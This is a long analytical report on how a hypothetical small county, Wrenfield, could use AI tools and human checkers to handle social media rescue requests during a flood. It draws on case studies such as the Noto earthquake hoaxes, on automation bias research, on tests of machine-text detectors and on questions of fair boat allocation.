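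Checking a 15-sentence summary against its source posts takes 15 minutes if each sentence draws on three posts and each post takes 20 seconds to check. If a new summary comes out every hour, this takes up a quarter of one checker's time, which is manageable. A 60-sentence summary would take up all of it.

Place names need a separate check because generative AI can invent them. In January 2026, the US National Weather Service's Missoula office posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map that included two towns that don't exist. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10 per cent chance of high winds and placed "Whata Bod" outside the worst of them. The agency confirmed that the errors came from generative AI, according to Mellen's Washington Post article *‘Whata Bod’*. A local office had used AI to draw the base map.

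The map carried Saturday's forecast, but the office did not delete the post until Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. An agency spokeswoman nevertheless said that staff had corrected the map quickly. OECD's *AI-Generated Weather Maps Invent Fake Idaho Towns, Raising Trust Concerns* (2026) records the case as an AI incident. It is not public whether anyone reviewed the map before it went out. If someone did, they missed errors that a resident of Camas Prairie could have spotted in seconds. The agency neither prohibited AI in public material nor commonly used it there, and it had lost hundreds of employees in the previous year.

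The wind was mild, and the error mostly caused embarrassment. If a rescue map showed an invented street, a crew would go looking for it. Software can catch invented names by comparing every label with the county's list of places, which takes almost no effort. This check would not catch Westfold mislabeled as "Easton", because both towns are real.

### More alerts than staff can check

Because genuine requests are so rare among the posts collected, software with a 2 per cent false positive rate raises 2,450 alerts in Wrenfield's three-day flood. Three minutes is enough for a first look at a post, but the full procedure includes searches and phone calls, so five minutes is a fairer average. At that pace, checking the alerts takes about 204 hours.

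Six people who each work one twelve-hour shift provide 72 hours, enough to check 864 posts. Wrenfield has three employees, so it would have to borrow the other three. If all six return for the second and third days, they can check 2,592 posts in total. That would be enough if alerts arrived evenly, but they do not. If 60 per cent come in the first 24 hours, 606 will still be waiting at the end of that day. With three people on duty at any time, checking a combined 36 posts an hour, the last of those 606 will wait almost 17 hours. *Social Media Analytics by Virtual Operations Support Teams in disaster management* (2022) cites a German survey in which 47 per cent of adults expected an emergency agency to respond on social media within an hour.

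Better software reduces the problem, but even a product that met Wrenfield's limit of 0.5 per cent would raise 958 alerts, which would take at least 80 hours to check.

A checker can sample the backlog to estimate how many posts are genuine. Suppose the checker picks 60 of the 606 waiting posts at random and spends five hours on them. If 12 are genuine, then about 120 of the 606 probably are, and the true number is likely between 70 and 190. The director can use this estimate to ask the state for more people. Sampling does little for the households, since it finds only 12 of them.

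Sampling works even less well on the posts the software did not flag. About 40 of these 97,550 posts are genuine requests, or one in 2,400, so a checker could read random posts for days without finding one. Searching for phrases such as "can't get down" is more productive, as is looking for streets where the gauges show deep water and nobody is posting.

Responders can reach more people if they rank the backlog well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching human control to the stakes, with a person deciding each case where the potential loss is high or the people affected are vulnerable. In Wrenfield, every post that mentions a child, medical equipment or someone who cannot walk could get the full check immediately. Reports of flooded roads could go straight to the trend map, marked as unchecked.

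A ranking depends on what people wrote. "14 Mill St help" looks less urgent than a long, articulate plea, though its writer may have had only one hand free and almost no battery. Checkers should therefore take one post in five at random from the lower half of the list. If many of those are genuine emergencies, the ranking is failing and the office can abandon it. The commander should approve the ranking criteria, as with any ranking of needs.

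### Trained volunteers

Montgomery County, Maryland, has recruited residents to read posts. Its Virtual Emergency Response Team had about 1,000 registered volunteers in 2023, of whom 45 contributed regularly, according to Route Fifty's *AI helps responders mine social media for public safety insights*. Being in the county was the only requirement, though the county encouraged volunteers to take an online FEMA course on social media in emergencies. The training warns about recurring fakes, such as a film image of sharks in the streets of New York that circulated during Hurricane Sandy. Volunteers record what such posts show as an emergency only if they can verify it.

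The team first sent in its own photos and reports of floods through an online form, then began searching social media with a tool called Citizen Helper. In a research project linked to the team, trained volunteers label tweets by relevance and type, and the software learns from their labels. Chris Zobel, a Virginia Tech professor on the project, said in the Augusta Free Press article *Project teams humans, AI to scan social media posts for risk data* that this works particularly well with local experts, who understand the context of a message. For example, a Wrenfield volunteer would know that there are two Mill Streets.

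If each of the 45 regulars gave four hours, they could check 2,160 posts, which with the 864 checked by staff would cover the whole flood. But Montgomery County has more than a million residents. At the same rate of volunteering, Wrenfield would have about five regulars, who could check a total of 240 posts if each gave four hours. Some of them would also be dealing with flooding in their own homes. The team's leader, Katelyn Keegan, said that people outside the disaster area can read posts when those inside it are too busy. Her volunteers have analysed posts from Hurricane Dorian in the Caribbean and earthquakes in Nepal.

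A small county would therefore do better to share a team with others. Germany's Federal Agency for Technical Relief set up such a team in 2016, and it now has over 60 specialised volunteers, according to DKKV's *Social Media in Civil Protection and Disaster Management*. During the floods of July 2021, 22 of its analysts worked remotely as part of Wuppertal's emergency operations centre. They sorted information from eight platforms into 23 categories and were more likely to prioritise posts about threats to health and safety, such as requests for help. Officials who answered a survey afterwards said that the analysts had improved their awareness of the situation. This shows that the officials valued the work, but not that the reports were accurate.

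The German teams have more structure than Montgomery County's. *VOST Methodenhandbuch* (Müller, Frings and colleagues, 2024), a handbook for such teams, says that an agency calling out a team must give it an unambiguous assignment, and includes a section on protecting volunteers from psychological harm. Wrenfield would also have to protect the people in the posts, so volunteers should sign a confidentiality agreement, work inside the county's system and see only the posts assigned to them. They can do the first four steps of the procedure, but a county employee should make the call and set the label.

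### Scoring posts for plausibility

Another way to shorten the queue is to have an LLM judge which posts are believable. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto tried this in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026), using a collection of over 200,000 posts from six earthquakes, including those in Nepal in 2015 and Haiti in 2021. Their results list 28,681 scored posts.

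The LLM first sorts each post into categories such as affected people or damaged infrastructure. It then receives the post again, together with an estimate of the earthquake's impact at the location from PAGER, a US Geological Survey system that calculates the strength of shaking, the number of people exposed to it, and the likely deaths and losses. The LLM gives the post a plausibility score from 1 to 5 for how well it fits those conditions, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for that judgement. It does this three times with different amounts of randomness, and the software averages the results. Posts then fall into four groups, divided at a plausibility of 3 and a confidence of 50, and the LLM writes a separate report on each group.

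Douglas and colleagues measured whether the scores varied from post to post and whether the four reports differed from one another and from an ordinary summary, but they did not test the scores against the truth. The scores did vary, most of all for the 2014 earthquake in Napa, California, and in several cases the reports differed too. But random numbers would also vary, so the results do not show that a post scored 5 is more likely to be true than one scored 2. The confidence scores are also doubtful, since a large share were at the maximum of 100 and LLMs are known to overstate their certainty when asked.

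The LLM can give a true report from an unexpected place a low score because it compares the report with an estimate for a wide area. Douglas and colleagues give the example of the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, which brought down a high-rise building in distant Bangkok but caused limited damage elsewhere in the city. A post about the collapse might have received a low plausibility score with high confidence, as would a confidently stated rumour. In Wrenfield, a blocked culvert could flood a street on a hill that every river forecast shows as dry. Responders could easily dismiss a report from a household there, and no crew would already be nearby.

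The reverse error is just as possible, since a made-up plea about a street known to be under water would fit the estimate. Douglas and colleagues present the method as a way to organize posts for human analysts and say it is not a fact-checking tool. A county could therefore use the scores to decide which posts to read together, but it should not use them to decide which posts to skip, and it should read the low-plausibility, high-confidence group early. The method also needs structured impact estimates for each location, which may not exist for floods on a small river.

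### Whether human review works

All of these procedures rely on a person noticing when the software is wrong, and automation bias is the main reason to doubt that people will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of older automated systems in aviation and monitoring acted on incorrect advice and overlooked problems the system had not flagged. It adds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

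In the experiment closest to a flood control room, people trusted the software too little. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency call centre for signs of cardiac arrest. When the software flagged a call, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Among 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The software had detected all 654, but dispatchers who saw the alert still missed 22 out of 318.

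About 82 per cent of the Copenhagen alerts were false, almost the same share as in Wrenfield. The trial did not establish why dispatchers disregarded them, but someone who sees more than four false alarms for every real one has reason to doubt the next alert. A county that worries only about checkers who accept the output too readily could overlook those who no longer trust it.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians limited time in a simulated emergency to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. About 56 per cent of their decisions were right without AI support. With a display that summarised the case and then made a recommendation, 64 to 68 per cent were right, even though a quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. In 71 cases, a wrong recommendation appeared while a decision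 was still open, and the clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two of them. Most clinicians had made up their minds before the recommendation arrived.

Pilots were more easily led by AI in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a simulation in which they had to choose an airport for a diversion. In one scenario, the AI favoured Hanover, where traffic was a problem. Six of the eight pilots who received a recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. With two other forms of AI support, the numbers were four and three. Groups of eight are too small to measure the size of the effect reliably, but its direction is worrying because these were trained professionals doing their own job.

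It may matter whether the person or the machine judges first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments suggesting that people under time pressure stick to their starting point, whether that is a machine's prediction or their own decision. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), it is still unclear whether time pressure makes automation bias worse in general. Wrenfield could hide the pin until the checker has read the post and typed in the town. This would take a few seconds per post, and in some studies people who had to decide first also rejected more of the machine's correct advice.

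Whether a checker catches other errors depends on how hard they are to see. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company tables on greenhouse gas emissions. They caught 82 per cent of mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the rules of the task. A checker is likewise more likely to notice that 14 Mill Street has become 41 than that a sentence is slightly more certain than its source.

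Participants rejected fewer wrong figures when they then had to supply the right ones, so the county's "reject" button should not open a form. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. People sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Choosing them as checkers in rescue work would mean turning away more real pleas.

Beck and colleagues recruited online workers, who had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the other studies of that kind found a much weaker bias. Figures from online workers may therefore describe a new volunteer better than they describe an officer who has worked in Wrenfield for ten years.

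### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks governments rely far too much on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and Green argues that training them or having the software explain itself does not solve this. Second, as a result, requiring human review makes a faulty system look safe, so agencies adopt it, and when it causes harm they and the vendor can blame the reviewer. In a Financial Times interview quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he added that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases. A Wrenfield checker with 144 posts in a twelve-hour shift fits that description.

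*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 study in which Green and Yiling Chen had participants decide pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) responds to the worry that oversight merely legitimises imperfect systems by arguing that the useful question is when oversight is effective. On that view, a review may fail because the reviewer lacked time, information or authority, all of which an agency can supply. The Copenhagen trial is a problem for this view because its dispatchers were trained, had authority and could question the caller, yet the alerts did not measurably help them.

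Checking a rescue request also differs from reviewing a risk score, the kind of task behind Green's criticism. A person reviewing a risk score has much the same file that the algorithm used, whereas Wrenfield's checker can phone the neighbour and learn something the software didn't have. Green's objection is therefore weaker for leads that staff confirm by another route. It is much stronger for a ranking of 160 households, because the reviewer has only the same posts to go on and a phone call won't show that the household ranked 90th should be 4th.

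Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its human oversight works, before a public review decides whether to approve it. A small county can produce some of that evidence with a reliance drill. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes this as an exercise in which the organisers deliberately make an AI system produce errors and see whether its users report them. Wrenfield could put 20 wrong pins and false summary lines into its yearly flood exercise without telling the checkers which ones they are. It should not do this during a real flood, because checking the planted errors would take time away from real posts. If the checkers catch only 11 of the 20, the county board should see that result before it lets anyone dispatch a boat based on their checks.

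## Handling false, copied and machine-written reports

Strangers add errors during a real disaster, much as colleagues plant them in a reliance drill. The best-documented case is the earthquake that struck Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024.

### False rescue requests after the Noto earthquake

NICT's D-SUMM software found 1,091 reports seeking rescue in its sample of posts from the first 24 hours, and NICT estimated that 104 of them, nearly one in ten, were false. For the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, NICT judged only one of 573 reports to be false, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

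NICT looked for addresses that do not exist and for content that matched reports about known hoaxes. It did not check on site, so the ministry warns that some of the estimates may be wrong. The software had also found other posts that contradicted 254 of the requests, but at least 150 of these were not among those NICT judged false. An agency that deleted every contradicted request would have discarded more possibly real requests than false ones.

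X reported a much larger figure to the ministry, about 21,000 false or misleading posts related to rescue requests. The ministry does not say what period this figure covers, so it is hard to compare with NICT's count.

Much of the false material was copied. Many accounts posted identical requests, and some named districts that do not exist in the affected area, according to the Nippon.com article *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*. A NICT representative told the site that more people were using copied or false content to gain views. In summer 2023, X had begun sharing advertising revenue with users based on their views, as 楊 (2026) explains in *假訊息如何趁虛而入*. A University of Tokyo researcher estimated that about 90 per cent of the users who posted duplicates did not normally use Japanese, so some may have been unable to read the requests they copied.

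Other people posted false pleas to get money directly. Slides from the University of Tokyo describe posters who asked for donations to an individual, or who invited private messages and then requested a transfer. The same slides list goodwill as a possible motive for copying, because someone who cannot help in person may repost a plea in the hope that a rescuer will see it. Ryall, in *Fake posts about Japan earthquake put spotlight on nuisance actors, scammers*, notes that such users amplify a false message and make it look legitimate.

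The false pleas are hard to spot from their wording. *Telling Real from Fake in Disaster Times*, another Nippon.com article, cites a dubious post about a friend's family who could not get out because their front door had warped. The granddaughter's true post about Mill Street is also second-hand, emotional and short on detail.

In some of the areas worst hit by the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake, false posts led people to ask local governments and other authorities to send help, and rescue teams arrived to find nobody in need. This finding comes from interviews with 57 organisations in the region for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025). The published summary does not give the number of such trips. In a questionnaire for the same survey, about 5 per cent of residents said that uncertain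 information had caused them actual harm or inconvenience. The figure was 32.6 per cent among people staying in the area temporarily, who presumably knew it less well.

At about 7 p.m. on the day of the earthquake, a 25-year-old company employee in Saitama Prefecture, far from the damage, began posting false claims that his family was trapped under a collapsed house. He is believed to have made a dozen such posts, using an address in the city of Wajima that he had copied from a map on his phone, according to The Japan Times. Police officers went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody hurt. Ishikawa police arrested the man in July 2024. He admitted the allegations and said he had wanted a lot of responses.

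He also exposed whoever lived at that address. Strangers could read that the house had collapsed with a family inside, and relatives of the real occupants might have believed it. Limiting what agencies collect would not have prevented this, because the address was public before any agency saw it. An agency can limit the damage by keeping unconfirmed addresses off shared maps and telling the occupants what has happened.

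The Wajima plea reached the police through a person rather than software. Someone outside the prefecture saw the posts and alerted the city government. An agency that reads no posts can therefore still send a crew to a hoax, because worried readers will phone it in. Wrenfield's call-takers should ask anyone who reports a trapped family how they know, because ten callers who have all read the same post are still only one source.

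### What Japan built, and the earthquakes that followed

Nine Japanese organisations, including Fujitsu, NEC and the University of Tokyo, began a joint project to detect and analyse false information. They planned to collect text and images, with details of who posted them and from where, then use AI to look for contradictions and judge the possible effect on society. Jiji Press' *1 Year On* gave the end of March 2026 as the target date. Location and account details should help to expose false pleas, such as one from a man in Saitama who claims to be under a house in Wajima. Contradictions need to be interpreted cautiously, because most of the contradicted pleas in the Noto figures were not among those NICT judged false.

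On 8 December 2025, a powerful earthquake hit Aomori Prefecture in northern Japan. Videos that looked like news reports, apparently made with generative AI, put the epicentre in Tokyo Bay and claimed that a record tsunami had struck Miyagi Prefecture. Other users posted film of old tsunamis as if it were new, according to Jiji Press' *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media* (2025). These falsehoods were about the earthquake and tsunami, so they were more likely to mislead an agency about a whole region than to send a crew to one house.

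Another severe earthquake, of magnitude 7.1, struck Kumamoto on 28 July 2026. The communications ministry warned about false information that evening, according to ケータイ Watch's *総務省、SNS上のデマに注意喚起 熊本県で震度7* (2026), whereas after the Noto earthquake it had waited until the next day. Despite the faster warning, someone posted that night claiming to be buried alive. The post received more than 300,000 views, but the address it gave did not exist, and X later suspended the account. 설's *외국인이 폭발물 설치했다"⋯日 구마모토 강진에 '가짜뉴스' 확산* (2026) also describes AI-made news videos about a real explosion at a shopping mall, and users passing off Noto earthquake footage of a different mall as new.

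Someone else asked for electronic donations, claiming that their mother, who worked at a restaurant in that mall, had died. The restaurant's operator said that all its employees there were safe, according to Jiji Press' *Expert Warns of Disinformation over Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026). Two weeks after the earthquake, News On Japan's *Fake Images of Kumamoto Earthquake Spread Online* reported that a third party had apparently used AI to alter a press photograph of a resident of the town of Hikawa and spread the result.

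The volume of posts was itself harmful. *「Twitterを返して」熊本地震の重要情報が埋もれるXがダメすぎ デマ止まらずインプレゾンビが拡散する始末* (J-CAST ニュース, 2026) described users lamenting that posts from accounts chasing views had buried important information on X, which had worked almost as emergency infrastructure after the 2011 earthquake. In a system that analyzes posts, such volume lowers the base rate of relevant posts, because each copied plea or conspiracy theory that matches the query adds an irrelevant post and another chance of a false alert.

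Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Präfekturen schließen sich im Kampf gegen Falschmeldungen nach Katastrophen zusammen* that by late September Japanese prefectures had formed a group to act jointly against false posts after disasters. View counts from Kumamoto measure how much attention the false posts received, so they cannot establish whether false pleas had become more common than the one in ten at Noto.

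### A fabricated picture of a damaged bridge

A false report can also stop a working service. On the night of 3 December 2025, people across Lancashire in north-west England felt a magnitude 3.3 earthquake. No damage was reported, but a picture soon spread that appeared to show a partly collapsed railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, delaying 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) reported that the bridge reopened at around 2 a.m.

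The financial cost is unclear. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary from the law firm CMS, asked who should pay for the delays and noted that nobody had opened a formal investigation or verified where the image came from. The railway expert Tony Miles said, in a BBC passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter defrost, that few passengers would have noticed because most trains at that hour carried freight or sleeping passengers. Miles thought the larger cost was sending an inspection team, which could disrupt its work for days. The same picture would have delayed many more people at 8 a.m.

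Futurism wrote that officials had taken the image at face value. But Hendy (2025), a British transport minister, told Parliament in *Railways* that Network Rail had treated it like any unconfirmed report from the public. In such cases, staff slow or stop trains and send an inspector, and meanwhile check the claim against drivers' reports, cameras and sensors on the structure. Stopping the trains was sensible because the picture might have been real, a collapsed bridge could have killed people, and the delay was short.

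That reasoning works less well when there are many false reports. Someone with an image generator can produce pictures of ten damaged bridges in a few minutes, and each may need its own inspection. Cameras and sensors let staff dismiss some pictures without sending anyone. Wrenfield could check its main bridges this way with a list of cameras and the phone numbers of people who live beside the bridges.

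Asking a chatbot is a poor way to check whether a picture is genuine. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) describes two errors made after a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon that year. The chatbot Grok told users that an AI-generated image of an injured man appeared to be a real photo, and Google's image search tool described the same picture as a still from a BBC report.

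### Why detecting machine writing does not solve this

A vendor may offer to filter out machine-written posts before anyone reads them. In CrisisFake (September 2026), Zhou and Zhan tested whether software can do this with disaster posts. They took 3,000 real posts from nine disasters, including Hurricane Harvey and an earthquake in Mexico, and prepared four versions of each, for a total of 12,000 texts.

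The first version was the original post. For the second, an LLM corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation. For the third, software reduced the original to a list of facts, such as "earthquake, Philippines, magnitude 7.2, 82 dead", and an LLM wrote a new post from the list without seeing the original wording. The fourth was the third with a little fear, sadness, anger or hope added. A good detector should classify the first two as human-written and the last two as machine-written.

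Zhou and Zhan ran fourteen detector set-ups, combining three methods with models from up to five families. Two of the methods measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, on the theory that machines choose more predictable words. The third asks an LLM whether a person or an AI wrote the post. Each set-up's score is the chance that it rates a random machine-written post as more machine-like than a random human-written one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

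The fourteen scores ranged from 0.402 to 0.517. Twelve were below 0.5, so those detectors tended to rate the machine-written posts as more human than the ones people wrote.

A better test for rescue work is how many machine-written posts a detector catches while rarely flagging human ones. Using posts from separate disasters, Zhou and Zhan set each cut-off so that the detector would flag at most 5 per cent of human posts. On the test posts, the best of the fourteen caught 3.6 per cent of the machine-written ones and flagged 5.5 per cent of the human ones. A looser cut-off did not help. One set-up caught 99.7 per cent of machine-written posts, but only by flagging almost everything, including 99.8 per cent of human posts.

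A fifteenth detector, designed for social media, scored 0.521. At its normal cut-off, it flagged 39.0 per cent of machine-written posts and 37.8 per cent of human ones. If Wrenfield discarded every post this detector flagged, and the detector flagged rescue requests at the same rate as other human posts, the county would discard about 189 of 500 rescue requests written by people.

### The better score of 0.817

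Zhou and Zhan got one result that looked much stronger by retraining only the final scoring step of the social media detector, using posts from other disasters. The detector's score rose to 0.817, and at a strict cut-off it caught 28.1 per cent of machine-written posts while flagging 1.7 per cent of human ones.

To check what the retrained detector had learned, they then built a much simpler classifier that received only seven surface features of each post, not the text itself: a stray "RT" (the old marker for a retweet), a user mention, a hashtag, a link, a long dash, the word count and the character count. In distinguishing original human posts from plain machine-written ones, this classifier scored 0.784 and the retrained detector scored 0.733.

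Several of those features came from how the researchers had prepared the data. For example, the LLM had sometimes invented usernames, and deleting them left "RT" on its own in 10.8 per cent of the machine-written posts and almost none of the human ones. When Zhou and Zhan removed such clues from every post and retrained the detector, its score on that comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594, a loss of about 60 per cent of its apparent skill. Its score on all four versions together fell only to 0.735, so some signal remained. Part of that signal may reflect the emotional phrasing of the fourth version, since the detector could also tell that version from the third, although a machine had written both.

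Emotion affected the other detectors too. One set-up caught 3.0 per cent of the plain machine-written posts and 1.1 per cent of the emotional ones, which matters because invented pleas are usually emotional. Light proofreading of human posts barely changed the scores, which is mildly reassuring for victims who use a spelling corrector. However, Zhou and Zhan did not test translation, which changes every word.

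The machine-written posts in the study all came from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers had trained to imitate disaster posts, with a larger LLM repairing faulty ones. Another model's posts might be easier to recognise. The human posts date from 2012 to 2017, before people wrote with chatbots, so today's human and machine posts could be harder to tell apart. Whichever model is used, a detector that looks at text alone cannot distinguish identical posts. In 7 per cent of the sets, the proofread human post and the machine's post were identical, because there are only so many ways to report a death toll in one sentence.

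### Who wrote a post and whether it is true

Even a perfect detector would only identify who or what wrote a post, while a rescue team needs to know whether someone needs help. A machine-written post can describe a real emergency, and a post written by a person can be false.

| | Someone needs help | Nobody needs help |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the words | The granddaughter's post about Mill Street | The Wajima plea, which a man apparently typed himself |
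| A machine wrote the words | A plea that an LLM translated from Spanish | A plea that an LLM invented to attract views |

A filter against machine writing would remove both posts in the bottom row and keep the Wajima hoax. It would do the most harm to people who use an LLM because they write poor English, have a disability that makes typing hard, or are too frightened to compose a message. Some of these people are less able to phone for help.

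A stranger who reposts a real plea for help to collect money has a bad motive, but the family in the post may still be trapped. The copy may also be the only version the county has, if the original didn't match its query. Wrenfield should group copies and trace them to the first writer, then judge the need by what that writer can confirm.

Even at its reported accuracy, the retrained detector would still be a poor filter. If one in ten of Wrenfield's 500 rescue requests were false, as at Noto, and a machine had written every false one, the detector would catch about 14 of the 50. It would also flag about eight of the 450 real requests. Zhou and Zhan conclude that a detector may serve as one uncertain signal among several, but should not be used to decide which posts get through. A county could respond to a flag by asking the writer a question, but should not move the post down the queue because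 of it.

### The remaining defences and what they cost

**Independent confirmation** is the only defence that checks whether the claim itself is true, and it works on original, copied and machine-written reports alike. However, it is slow. Nobody knows which 50 of the 500 requests are false, so a checker has to confirm all of them, which takes nearly 42 hours at five minutes each. The county can save a little of this time by automatically searching for addresses that do not exist. This search would have caught the "buried alive" post in Kumamoto but missed the Wajima plea, which used a real address from a map. It would also flag requests from frightened people who mistype a street name, so the county should reply to any request that fails the search and ask for the address again.

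Checking **account history** takes less time per post. A checker can see in a minute that an account has asked for rescue in two cities on the same day, or posted identical pleas after an earlier disaster. These are strong signs of copying. A new account is a much weaker sign, since someone may have created it that night because 911 did not answer. Language is also a risky test. Most of the accounts that copied Noto pleas did not normally use Japanese, but a foreign tourist trapped in a collapsed hotel would not either. The privacy limit on past posts applies here too, so checkers may open them only for a live lead and may not save them.

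**Signed images** carry a record, attached by a camera or editing program, of when and how someone made the picture. This could expose the old mall footage from Noto immediately. But a missing signature means very little while most people's phones and apps do not add one, and an agency that trusted only signed pictures would favour people with newer phones. Watermarks, which an AI company hides in the text or images its model produces, can identify the output of companies that take part. However, as Zhou and Zhan point out, editing may weaken them, and a person who wants to deceive can choose a model that does not add them.

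**Platform cooperation** could do more than any county can, because the platform can see where an account logs in, which accounts act together and who is earning money from views. It can also suspend an account, although in Kumamoto the false plea had already spread widely. Japan has found it hard to hold platforms to such cooperation. From 5 January 2024, the communications ministry asked the major platforms for daily reports on deleted posts and suspended accounts. After hearings that February and March, it still could not establish the total number of such actions in Japan for nearly all of them. A county of 120,000 people has far less influence than a national ministry, so it would do better to act through its state or a group of agencies, as the Japanese prefectures have. A platform under pressure to delete false pleas quickly will also delete some real ones, so Wrenfield should ask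 platforms to label doubtful pleas and tell the county about them before removing anything.

**Criminal penalties** punish some hoaxers, but too late to help a crew. The police took almost seven months to arrest the man who posted the Wajima plea, on suspicion of fraudulent obstruction of business. They had also arrested someone over a 2016 post claiming that a lion had escaped from a zoo after the Kumamoto earthquake, yet false pleas still multiplied at Noto. The threat of arrest may have deterred some people, but nobody can measure how many. It is unlikely to deter someone abroad who copies pleas for a share of advertising revenue. A broad law could also discourage people from passing on pleas in good faith. The granddaughter might have stayed silent if she had needed to be certain of the facts before posting. Any penalty should therefore apply only to people who know that their plea is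 false.

**Verified request channels** let people ask for help in a way that the agency can check, such as an official form that requires a phone number and a location. People can still lie, but doing so is riskier, and staff have a number to call. On 19 January 2024, 18 days after the Noto Peninsula earthquake, Ishikawa Prefecture opened a registration service for people who had fled to places other than official shelters. By noon on 22 January it had 2,648 entries, 2,399 through the messaging app LINE and 249 by phone, according to 石川県's *避難所以外で避難生活を送る方の情報登録窓口の対象者の拡大について* (2024). The service collected details for later support, not for rescue, but it shows that people will give their details to an official channel when it works through an app they already use.

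A rescue form would have to be ready before the flood, and someone would have to watch it day and night. An unwatched form would be worse than none, because people would stop trying other ways to get help. In Europe, inviting such messages may also make the software that sorts them more likely to fall under the AI Act's rules on emergency calls. For Wrenfield, the form is still probably the best addition to ordinary checking. Staff can reply to a public plea with a link to it, and move the request into the confirmed list once someone answers the phone. They should keep reading public posts, since a person on a roof with 3 per cent battery left may never open the link.

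## Allocating rescue teams and supplies from the picture

A checker can confirm that a request on the map is real, but this doesn't help households that never posted. If the commander allocates boats according to the map, they will go to households that posted at the expense of those that didn't.

Suppose Wrenfield has borrowed nine boats from its neighbours and now has thirteen. The flood has trapped 100 households in Easton, 100 in Westfold and 100 on the farms upriver. Forty of the trapped households in Easton post a request, as do 20 in Westfold and 5 on the farms. All the requests are genuine, and the map shows them all in the right place. Sharing the boats in proportion to requests gives Easton eight, Westfold four and the farms one.

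As before, a boat collects one household at a time and a round trip takes 45 minutes. If crews also find the neighbours who did not post, they clear Easton in about nine and a half hours and Westfold in just under 19. The one boat at the farms takes 75 hours. Splitting the boats equally would have cleared all three districts in a little over 17 hours.

| What the commander goes by | Easton | Westfold | Upriver farms |
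|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine posts | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Genuine posts plus 65 fabricated ones in Easton | 10.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Genuine posts, corrected for posting rates | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| The same correction, with the farms' rate misjudged as 10% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.6 |

The second row adds one fabricated request in Easton for every genuine request in the county. Zhou and Zhan warn that many such posts could create a false cluster of need and divert boats or medical teams. In this row, Westfold loses half its boats, although nobody has posted anything false about Westfold. Easton does not benefit either, because if its crews go to all 65 invented addresses, they need nearly 12 hours to clear the town, even with the extra boats. A count of wasted trips, like those after the Noto earthquake, leaves out the harm to other districts.

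The correction in the third row divides each district's requests by the share of households in need that post. This gives an estimate of 100 households in need in each district (40 ÷ 0.4, 20 ÷ 0.2 and 5 ÷ 0.05). The correction only works on confirmed requests. If the 65 fabricated requests were included, Easton would appear to have about 262 households in need and would get 7.4 boats.

Nobody knows the posting rates during a flood, but even a rough guess improves the allocation. If the commander guesses that 10 per cent of farm households post, when the true figure is 5, the farms get 2.6 boats and wait 29 hours instead of 75. A guess of 20 per cent would still give them 1.4 boats, more than they would get if the commander went by the raw posts.

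Small counts are a more serious problem. If each of the 100 farm households independently has a 5 per cent chance of posting, the number of posts will usually be between one and ten. Dividing by the correct rate gives an estimate of 20 to 200 households. If no posts arrive, the estimate is zero whatever the rate.

Crews can improve the guess by asking people whether they posted, but only at houses they found by knocking on doors, since everyone they reached because of a post will say yes.

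### Who posts and who does not

Real posting rates are hard to measure because a researcher has to know how many households were in trouble, including those that didn't post. Most studies instead compare areas to see whether those with poorer or older residents produced fewer posts about a storm.

In *Are vulnerable communities digitally left behind in social responses to natural disasters?*, Wang, Lam and colleagues compared Twitter use with social vulnerability in 628 counties before Hurricane Sandy hit the eastern United States in October 2012. They calculated tweets per resident from 16,913 tweets with coordinates, posted in the week before landfall. The vulnerability index combines 14 census measures, including poverty, age, limited English and lack of a car. After allowing for rainfall, population density and distance from the coast, they found that more vulnerable counties had fewer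 tweets per resident. Counties near the coast, which were in more physical danger, had more. These tweets came before the storm, so few can have been requests for rescue.

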